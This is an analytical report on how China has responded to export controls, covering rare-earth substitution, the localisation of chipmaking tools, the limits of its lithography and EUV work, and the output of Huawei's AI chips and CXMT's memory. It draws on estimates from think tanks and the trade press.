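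The researchers then simulated a Chinese export tax that tripled the price foreigners paid relative to Chinese buyers. National income outside China fell by 0.013% to 0.029% when firms could innovate in response, and by about three times as much, 0.041% to 0.076%, when technology stayed fixed. Innovation also cut China's gain from around 0.15% to 0.056%.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. China is the only supplier in the model, so foreign mines cannot open in response. The researchers also set the strength of the innovation response to match their patent results, so the model is not independent evidence for them.

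Alfaro and colleagues suggest that American chip controls may be having a similar effect in China, citing Nvidia executives who say so, but those executives want to sell more chips. An important difference is that most rare-earth users could still buy the metals at a higher price while they looked for ways to use less, whereas the chip controls are meant to stop some buyers from getting the chips at all.

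### Using less and producing elsewhere

Most of the response that Alfaro and colleagues measured came from using less of the rare earths rather than finding new sources. Toyota, Honda, Tesla and other manufacturers announced work on products with fewer or no rare earths. The Korean firm Daesung Electric patented a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnets and mentioned the price rise in its application. Such designs can have drawbacks. Replacing the rare-earth magnets in an electric car's motor with ordinary ferrite magnets makes it about 30% heavier.

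Building new supply was slower and riskier. The Australian company Lynas began production at its Malaysian plant in 2013, but the Malaysian government had approved the project in 2007, before the crisis. In California, the Mountain Pass mine reopened but soon shut again when its owner went bankrupt. It resumed work in 2018 under a new owner, with a Chinese mining company holding a minority stake.

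The two responses can work against each other. Prices fell after 2011, mainly because China relaxed its limits but also because manufacturers needed less of the metals. Lower prices helped manufacturers but made it harder for new mines to survive. A firm that cuts its use of a metal is less exposed to price rises, but it still needs a supplier for the rest.

China tightened its controls again in April 2025, restricting exports of several rare earths and of magnets made from them in response to new American tariffs. By then it mined about 60% of the world's rare earths and processed about 90%, according to Alfaro and colleagues. If those shares are right, other countries mined about 40% of the ore but processed only 10%, so roughly three-quarters of their ore must still have gone to China for processing. Fifteen years after the first limits, buyers had reduced their dependence on Chinese mines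 much more than on Chinese refineries, and China could still use its refineries to restrict supply.

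## How far has China replaced foreign chipmaking tools since 2019?

Chinese firms made about 35% of the tools that chip factories in China installed in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. They are strongest in machines that clean, etch and coat silicon wafers, and weakest in lithography, where factories still depend on the Dutch company ASML. South Korea's chipmakers had to find new sources for three chemicals in 2019, while China needs substitutes for the machines used at every step of production.

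### The controls on tools

Governments have tightened the rules on chipmaking tools in four rounds since 2019, and a fifth is before the US Congress.

| Date | Control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government refuses to let ASML sell EUV machines to China | In force |
| 2020 | The United States puts SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List | In force, though Washington has approved many licences |
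| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to all of China of tools for making advanced chips | In force, with more types of tool added since |
| 2023–24 | The Netherlands and Japan require licences for more tools, including advanced DUV machines | In force, but the Dutch can still approve one widely used model |
| April 2026 | Members of Congress propose the MATCH Act, which would cover most remaining immersion machines | Not yet law |

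ASML has sent no EUV machines to China since 2019, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*. The first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to block the sales (CNAS, 2025).

The SMIC listing was much looser. SemiWiki, an industry website summarising a congressional investigation, reports that the Commerce Department approved 110 of 196 licence applications for one toolmaker. The 2022 rules covered the whole country, but only for the most advanced tools. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that Chinese companies not barred by name could still buy many DUV machines, and that some unlisted firms were buying American equipment that listed ones could not.

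The Dutch rules of September 2023 covered ASML's NXT:2000i and more capable immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water. A year later the government extended them to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, though it can still approve sales of the 1980i case by case. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that the Dutch were letting some Chinese firms buy the 1980i to make older chips, although it can also make 7-nanometre ones. An earlier agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had a similar gap. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* noted that it did not specify how old a deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine had to be to escape control.

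The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would close most of this gap. Under the Senate version, Washington would have 150 days after enactment, and possibly 90 more, to persuade its allies to adopt matching rules (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If that failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign-made tools itself. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in November that his government was trying to stop the bill.

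By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but they had softened one provision. The Senate text would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for repairs and software updates at certain Chinese factories. The final version would not ban this work outright but would still require toolmakers to get US permission before servicing restricted machines, so its effect would depend on how often the US granted permission.

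### Cleaning, etching, deposition and inspection

To make a typical chip layer, a factory deposits a thin film, prints the pattern, etches, cleans and inspects. Chinese machines for deposition, etching and cleaning have reached volume production.

Cleaning is one of the steps where Chinese suppliers have made the most progress. Reuters reported in November 2026 that they already provide most of the cleaning and polishing tools at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off (*China's top flash memory chipmaker targets more homegrown tools for new factory*). ACM Research, which specializes in cleaning tools, had sales of $901 million in 2025.

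The Chinese share of etching and deposition tools passed 40% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. AMEC, a leading maker of etching machines, increased its revenue by more than 30% that year. Some of the hardest etching is in flash memory, where the machine must cut narrow holes through hundreds of stacked layers. YMTC plans chips with more than 300 layers, and Reuters reports that Chinese suppliers have made progress on the equipment for these deep structures.

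Naura, whose products include etching and deposition machines and furnaces, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2025. Its revenue in the first nine months of that year was 27.1 billion yuan, more than four times its total for 2020. It reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre production lines, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. CSIS thinks the recent gains in etching and deposition probably came mostly from equipment for older types of chip, so a 40% share of all etching machines may overstate Chinese firms' share on the most advanced lines.

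Inspection equipment is further behind. Chinese firms supplied about 25% of the equipment for measuring chips in 2025, and YMTC still relies on foreign suppliers for some sophisticated inspection tools. A factory with weak inspection finds its mistakes late, after spending money processing faulty wafers.

In March 2026 SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of YMTC, Naura and a chip-design software firm called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". An official of the equipment makers' trade association told Yicai Global that dozens of firms were making much the same tools for every process (*China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, 2026). *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers have record orders running into 2027, but that slow deliveries of components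 could delay the sales.

Chinese toolmakers' orders also reflect a government rule that, since the end of 2025, has required factories adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese makers. Sales inside China therefore cannot show whether factories would prefer Chinese machines if they had a free choice.

### What the localisation figures measure

The localisation rate is the share of a country's purchases or installed equipment that comes from domestic makers. Sources define the 35% figure for 2025 in both ways. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives it as a share of the tools installed at factories in China, while Tom's Hardware, citing China's semiconductor industry association, gives it as a share of factory purchases. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* and Soha's Vietnamese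 article *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* report lower figures from the brokerage Bernstein.

| Source | Chinese tools as a share of | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Tools installed at factories in China | 25% (2024) | 35% (2025) |
| Tom's Hardware | Purchases by Chinese factories | 10% (2022) | 35% (2025) |
| CSIS | The Chinese tool market | 10–15% (before the controls tightened) | 35% (2025) |
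| Bernstein, in Hindustan Times | Chipmaking-tool sales in China | Under 10% (2021) | Over 25% (2026) |
| Bernstein, in Soha | The Chinese market for wafer tools | 28% (2026, estimate) | 52% (2028, forecast) |
| Reuters | Equipment purchases at YMTC | Just over 50% (third factory) | 60–70% (target for fourth factory) |

"Installed" probably means installed during the year. If it meant every machine in use, the rise from 25% to 35% would be implausibly fast. If factories added a fifth to their stock of machines in 2025 and retired none, 85% of the new machines would have had to be Chinese to raise the overall share by ten points. That is far above any other estimate. Most of the equipment in Chinese factories is therefore probably still foreign, even if a third of the new machines are Chinese.

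China's share can also be higher when measured by number of machines than by spending. If 35 of every 100 new machines were Chinese and cost 30% less than foreign ones on average, they would account for 27% of spending. This could explain part of the gap between the 35% figure and Bernstein's, although the two may also cover different kinds of equipment.

Foreign firms' sales in China can grow even as Chinese toolmakers gain market share. An earlier CSIS study found that many American toolmakers were still selling more to China because the market was growing. They told CSIS that their sales would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been designing out American equipment, or changing their production lines so that they no longer need it.

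The YMTC figures cover a single company with more reason than most to avoid American tools, because the United States put it on the Entity List in December 2022. At its third factory, due to open in late 2026, Chinese suppliers account for just over half of equipment purchases, which is about what the government now requires of new capacity. Two unnamed people told Reuters that YMTC wants a Chinese share of at least 60% at its fourth factory and hopes for 70%. Construction should start in 2027, but the company has not placed formal orders. The sources expected most of the extra Chinese orders to be for cleaning, polishing and etching tools, for which YMTC has already tried Chinese machines in production.

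### How DUV machines print fine patterns

Lithography had the lowest localisation rate of the main chipmaking steps in 2025, at 18%. Most of the domestic equipment was for older chips or for packaging, when a factory encloses finished chips and connects them. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with several passes through imported DUV machines.

The width of the narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one pass is roughly

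*k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the printing process but cannot go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines. For 193-nanometre DUV light in a dry machine with an aperture of 0.93, the limit is about 52 nanometres. Putting water between the lens and the disc raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but its 13.5-nanometre light lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres.

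Names such as "7-nanometre" now identify a generation of chips rather than the width of a line. The finest wiring in that generation has lines and gaps of roughly 20 nanometres, too narrow for an immersion machine to print in one pass. The factory can print every second line, etch it, then shift the pattern and print the lines in between. Or it can deposit material along both sides of each printed line and remove the original, leaving two lines in place of one. It repeats these steps for finer patterns.

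Each additional pass takes time on the factory's scarcest machines, so a lithography machine that needs four passes for a layer can finish only a quarter as many discs an hour as it could with one. The passes must also line up. The NXT:1980i can match patterns printed on different machines to within 2.5 nanometres, an eighth of a 20-nanometre gap, and errors from several passes can add up. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects more alignment errors and defects, and fewer usable chips, than with EUV.

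Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield with this method at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Small losses at each step would be enough to produce that gap. If, hypothetically, the method added 35 steps and each spoiled 2% of the chips, an 80% yield would fall to 39%. Halving the yield doubles the cost of each usable chip, even before the factory pays for the extra steps. David Dai of Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

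### The stock of imported machines

Chinese-owned factories imported an estimated 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to a September 2026 report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. The total consists of about 270 NXT:1980i machines, 28 more advanced ones and about 45 older ones, according to *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. CTS estimates that Chinese factories bought about 90 of the 1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, more than half of the 343, for more than $13 billion.

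The total may overstate the number of machines now in use, because CTS did not subtract those that factories had retired or sent abroad. It excludes machines at foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. In Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, Anton Shilov finds the total plausible but notes that ASML's published accounts cannot confirm the annual purchases. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025. If CTS is right, Chinese-owned factories took about 70% of them in 2024 and 68% in 2025.

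The House committee also found that 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024 went to China, according to SemiWiki. That supports CTS's estimate for that year, though the committee's figure may include foreign-owned factories and CTS may have drawn on it. CTS also favours a complete ban on selling immersion machines to China, and a large stockpile helps its case. But *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist who is sceptical of such a ban, uses a similar estimate of 350 machines in operation.

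The buying has since slowed. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. ASML had attributed the high 2024 share partly to old orders delayed by supply shortages.

A machine bought to make older chips can later make advanced ones. The CTS report warns that a company could upgrade the factory that houses the machine, move the machine to another factory, or send partly finished wafers between factories. The stockpile therefore makes a future sales ban less effective, but the machines still need spare parts and repairs. Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese factories have prepared to lose ASML's help by using independent engineers and grey-market parts. ASML probably still has considerable leverage through maintenance, since no other company knows the machines as well.

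Using that leverage could also help a Chinese rival. The specialist @lithos_graphein predicted in Hindustan Times that if ASML had to stop servicing the machines, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a new Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. However, the softened MATCH Act might not end servicing at all.

### A Chinese immersion machine

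Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, has begun making immersion lithography machines in small numbers. The technology news site The Information reported the project on 27 July 2026, and Reuters then identified the company. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Reuters' source called this mass production but said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five machines had already been delivered for testing on production lines.

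Aishengna's lithography machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class patterns in one pass and could reach 7 nanometres with several passes. The company has not confirmed the reports or published figures for the machine's speed or accuracy. It took over engineers from two earlier lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. SMIC began testing a Yuliangsheng machine in 2025, and the Financial Times compared it to an ASML model from 2008.

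China's earlier record in lithography is a reason for caution. A roadmap for the government's Made in China 2025 programme called for domestic production of immersion machines before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. SMEE announced an immersion machine in 2023, but no factory ever used it. The company's most advanced product on sale is still a dry machine for 90-nanometre chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in July 2025 that China had made little progress in lithography over five years, according to Fang's *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (2025).

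Even if the new machine works, production would be small. Five machines are about 4% of the roughly 130 immersion systems that ASML sells in a year. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need 17 years to match the 343 that Chinese firms have imported. Aishengna also depends on Japanese components, and late deliveries have held back its output in 2026. Japan could therefore slow the programme by restricting parts, even if China no longer needed to buy complete machines.

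### Work on EUV

No Chinese EUV machine is known to have made a working chip. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet printed a pattern on a silicon wafer. According to CSIS, a team of former ASML engineers reportedly built it with parts from older, second-hand ASML machines. Huawei is said to coordinate more than 3,000 researchers working on the programme.

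Several other Chinese groups are working only on the light source. In the usual method, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin and turns them into a hot gas that gives off EUV light. A team led by Lin Nan, a former ASML researcher, has converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, while commercial use requires about 5.5%. At 3.42%, the laser needs about 1.6 times as much energy as it would at 5.5% to produce the same amount of light.

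In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair but did not switch it on. The company claims that the source produces more than 15 watts and that 90% of its components are made in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML has used 250-watt sources in volume production since 2018, and its current ones deliver about 600 watts. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to measure the light where the tin emits it, whereas ASML measures what is left after mirrors have collected and focused it. Langdao expects to need another three to five years to commercialise its source.

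Another company, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026 to develop its own EUV light source. Its founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop photoresist, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian news article. Those uses need far less light than mass production. A complete EUV machine also requires extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the silicon disc quickly and accurately. ASML buys parts for its EUV machines from more than 800 suppliers.

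The Chinese government wants its EUV machine to produce chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. Both dates are for the first chips, and volume production could come years later. ASML's early machines were printing test wafers in 2012 with light sources of about 11 watts, six years before the company had a 250-watt source in volume production.

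## How far has China replaced foreign AI chips and memory?

Chinese companies now make phone processors, AI chips and ordinary memory in large numbers, but their AI chips are years behind Nvidia's and many still contain foreign memory. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped almost as many AI chips in China as Nvidia did. The short supply of high-bandwidth memory currently limits Chinese output of AI chips more than anything else, and China has only begun to make this memory.

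### Huawei's phones

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could still make Huawei-designed chips for about a year, until Washington applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020. TSMC made Huawei's flagship processor that year, the Kirin 9000, on its 5-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei then had no manufacturer for a successor, and its phone business collapsed as its stock of chips ran down.

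The phone that Huawei released in August 2023 had a 7-nanometre-class processor from SMIC, so Huawei had a first working substitute about three years after losing TSMC as a supplier. Sales recovered more slowly. Huawei regained the lead in China's phone market in the second quarter of 2025 after four years, with 12.5 million phones and an 18.1% share, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in Világgazdaság's *Kínai mobiltelefonok* (2025). Chinese customers could have bought iPhones, some of which were also covered by government subsidies, so these sales are better evidence of competitiveness than sales of Chinese chipmaking tools, which a purchasing quota supports. But a phone's camera, software or brand can make up for a slower processor.

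The next big improvement came in late 2025 with Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the Canadian research firm TechInsights, identified the manufacturing process as N+3, a refinement of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. TechInsights judged N+3 well short of the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung, so Huawei's best phone chip of 2025 was made with a less advanced process than its best chip of 2020.

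SemiAnalysis took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 in 2026 and found that it performed like the chips in top Android phones of three years earlier and lagged further behind in energy efficiency. Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the teardown, gives the details. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6-nanometre process, but SMIC has to print some layers in four steps to achieve this. An Apple phone's efficiency core, built for light work, does 20% more integer arithmetic than Huawei's main core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. The graphics processor improved most, by 70% over its predecessor, but Qualcomm's latest is 2.4 times as fast.

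SMIC's N+3 process is 38% less dense overall than Intel's newest process, James (2026) reported in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*. Some commentators thought SMIC had overtaken Intel because the finest wires in N+3 are closer together. Intel spaced its wires more widely on purpose, because it delivers power through the back of the chip and so needs less room on the front.

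### Chinese designs, foreign factories

The controls on AI chips came later than those on Huawei and applied to all of China. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. In 2023 it tightened the limits to cover the weaker versions Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers.

By then Huawei knew how to design such chips. TSMC manufactured its Ascend 910 in 2019, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposes some of the controls. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that on paper it was the most powerful AI chip in the world. He said Huawei then made no AI chips until 2024, because it had lost access to TSMC, and that the new chip was substantially worse.

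Even the Chinese-designed replacements were often not made in China. Epoch AI, an AI research group, reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, in breach of the controls. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found processor dies (the silicon that does the computing) from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had replaced Nvidia's design but still relied on foreign factories. A US rule of November 2026 is meant to close the remaining ways for Chinese firms to have AI chips made at TSMC or Samsung, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*.

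Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same defect density would give a yield of about 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die (0.7 raised to the power 665/137) and 35% for a 400-square-millimetre one.

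### Nvidia's shrinking share in China

IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, or 34%, and Huawei 572,000, or 28%. The next largest suppliers were Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%, according to Baptista and Pan's Reuters article, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

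Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million of 1.9 million chips in the first half of 2025, or nearly two-thirds. The increase in Huawei's shipments, from just over 300,000, made up for about half of Nvidia's decline, and smaller Chinese firms supplied much of the rest. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

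Both governments influenced these figures. Washington limited which chips Nvidia could sell, and Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to import even those. According to Epoch AI, Chinese AI developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

Counting units also treats every chip as equal. Epoch AI instead converts chips into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 H100s per chip. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million for the whole world, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 per chip. Counting units therefore overstates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's worldwide output by a factor of more than six.

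IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it included, so its count could overstate or understate how much processing power Huawei supplied in China relative to Nvidia. At 0.59 of an H100 each, Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal about 340,000 H100s. If all of Nvidia's 678,000 chips had been H20s, a weakened model for China with less than a sixth of an H100's processing power, they would have equalled at most 110,000 H100s, and Huawei would have been well ahead. If they had all been H200s, which have about the same processing power as the H100, Nvidia would have supplied twice as much processing power as Huawei. IDC also did not say whether it counted smuggled chips, some of which are far more powerful.

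### Performance per chip

The Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 in the 4-bit arithmetic often used to run models. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire put Nvidia's advantage at about five times and expected it to reach 17 times by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI later estimated 17.5 times for 2027, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates used the companies' published plans. McGuire told ChinaTalk in October 2025 that the gap would be 26 times, so the multiple depends heavily on which chips are compared.

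McGuire also pointed out that Huawei's next chip, the 950, would have less processing power than its current one, the 910C. He suggested that SMIC might be struggling, or that TSMC had made most of the earlier chips. Epoch AI's explanation of the smaller dies fits both possibilities. McGuire served on the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced many of the controls, so he has some interest in showing that they work. But this part of his argument rests on figures that Huawei itself published.

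Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, releasing the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process would increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies and more dies per package. Epoch AI expects the 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200, which was released in late 2024. That would leave Huawei four years behind even if it kept to its plan.

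Huawei's chips compare better on other measures. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000. At those prices the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reportedly estimated that one B300 does the work of four Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* found this estimate broadly reasonable for running models, with a range of three to five Ascend chips per B300.

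### Bigger systems and weaker software

Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, acknowledged in 2025 that the company's individual chips could not match Nvidia's, according to IEEE ComSoc. His response was to connect many more of them. A standard Nvidia system links 72 chips with its fastest connections. Huawei already sells a system with 384 and planned one with 8,192 for the last quarter of 2026.

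The larger number does not translate directly into speed. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed at once. Huawei's 8,192-chip system has fast links between neighbouring chips, but data for distant chips has to cross shared connections that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much speed it loses. McGuire generously assumed no loss and still thought the systems would matter little, because Huawei could make only about 600 by 2027 even if it produced far more chips than most analysts expected.

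Software is a further handicap. Programmers control Nvidia chips with CUDA, which AI companies have been testing and improving for years, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek researchers found that the Ascend 910C delivered 60% of an H100's performance, although Epoch AI's figures imply about 80% on paper.

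Huawei may narrow the gap in software faster than the gap in hardware. It is spending 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) a year on open-source computing and on attracting developers, and the Ascend 950 supports the method of organising calculations that CUDA relies on. The controls also push Chinese developers to work on Ascend, which exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Switching to new chips is easier for running a finished model than for training one. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that by November 2026 an open-source project listed support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems.

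Chinese chipmakers and their supporters emphasise growth. Moore Threads reported third-quarter revenue almost 19 times that of a year earlier, and MetaX more than four times, though each company's revenue was still only about 1.5 billion yuan ($230 million). In July Sugon opened a cluster that it says can connect more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips. Analysts quoted by Global Times acknowledged that Chinese chips trail in top performance and software, and that shortages of memory, packaging and factory capacity limit output. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind", but he was campaigning to sell more chips there.

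### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output have been unreliable. In June 2025 the Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC later found that Huawei alone had shipped more than 300,000 in the first half. McGuire's main case for the full year was 400,000, with a deliberately high case of 800,000, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, between McGuire's main case of one million and his high case of two million. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 60% more than in the first.

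McGuire underestimated Huawei's chip count, but his conclusion about computing power holds up. His high case put Huawei's total computing power in 2026 at about 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI's estimate is just under 4%. Each Nvidia chip is so much more powerful that even large errors in Huawei's chip count don't change the conclusion. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, objected that Nvidia supplies much of the world, while Huawei sells mainly to China. McGuire replied that well over half of the world's AI compute is in the United States and that Huawei cannot meet demand even in China.

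His prediction that Huawei's share will keep falling depends on counting chips with imported memory. Huawei's output in 2026 includes many chips with foreign memory from before the controls, and that stock is running out. If one counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to shrink from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. Domestic production is growing faster than Nvidia's, from a tiny base, even though Huawei's total may slip to around 1% of Nvidia's.

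### CXMT and high-bandwidth memory

China has done better with ordinary memory. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. The teardown of the Kirin 9030 found CXMT's chips in the 16-gigabyte version of Huawei's flagship phone. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times as much as a year earlier, but a worldwide shortage had pushed up prices, so the amount of memory it sold grew much less. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites the research firm Counterpoint as putting CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter at 10%. An earlier news report, also citing Counterpoint, gave 7%. CXMT is the fourth-largest supplier by either figure.

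High-bandwidth memory is much harder to make. The maker has to connect the eight or more DRAM chips in each stack through thousands of tiny vertical channels and keep them cool. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. For example, if each of eight layers has a 96% chance of working, about 72% of stacks will be good, but at 84% only about 25% will be.

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024 to prepare for that December's export controls. Epoch AI thinks most of them went to Huawei. Smugglers have brought in more, at several times the normal price.

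CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips such as the B300, and by September 2026 had sent samples to T-Head and Cambricon. ANI's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers* quotes a Counterpoint analyst who called CXMT's capability "unproven at scale". In late October Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. SK Hynix and Samsung began selling HBM3E in 2024, and Samsung now sells the next generation, HBM4.

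At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to process almost three times as much silicon as SK Hynix to get the same number of good chips. Its plan to go ahead anyway shows how short of memory Chinese chip designers are. Its chips will also cost more than foreign equivalents, so they could not yet compete without the export controls.

### What limits output now

Huawei has designed its 2026 range around the memory it can get. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates.

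| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The 950PR is designed to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data to and from memory. Huawei saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which generates the answers. About a third of the units contain foreign high-bandwidth memory, but they supply about 43% of the computing power because the 910C is the stronger chip. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory may also prove too high, because Huawei scheduled the 950DT only for the last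 quarter of the year.

Memory appears to be scarcer than processor dies. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, CNAS estimated SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at 26%, against 90% at TSMC, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. About 140 of the Ascend 950's dies fit on a wafer. At that yield, each wafer gives about 15 chips if packaging ruins a fifth of the finished chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would then need around 6,000 wafers a month, an eighth of SMIC's expected capacity. Phone processors and other Chinese designers compete for the rest. This calculation is rough and leaves considerable room for error. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two other firms had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% because memory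 costs were making it harder to expand production.

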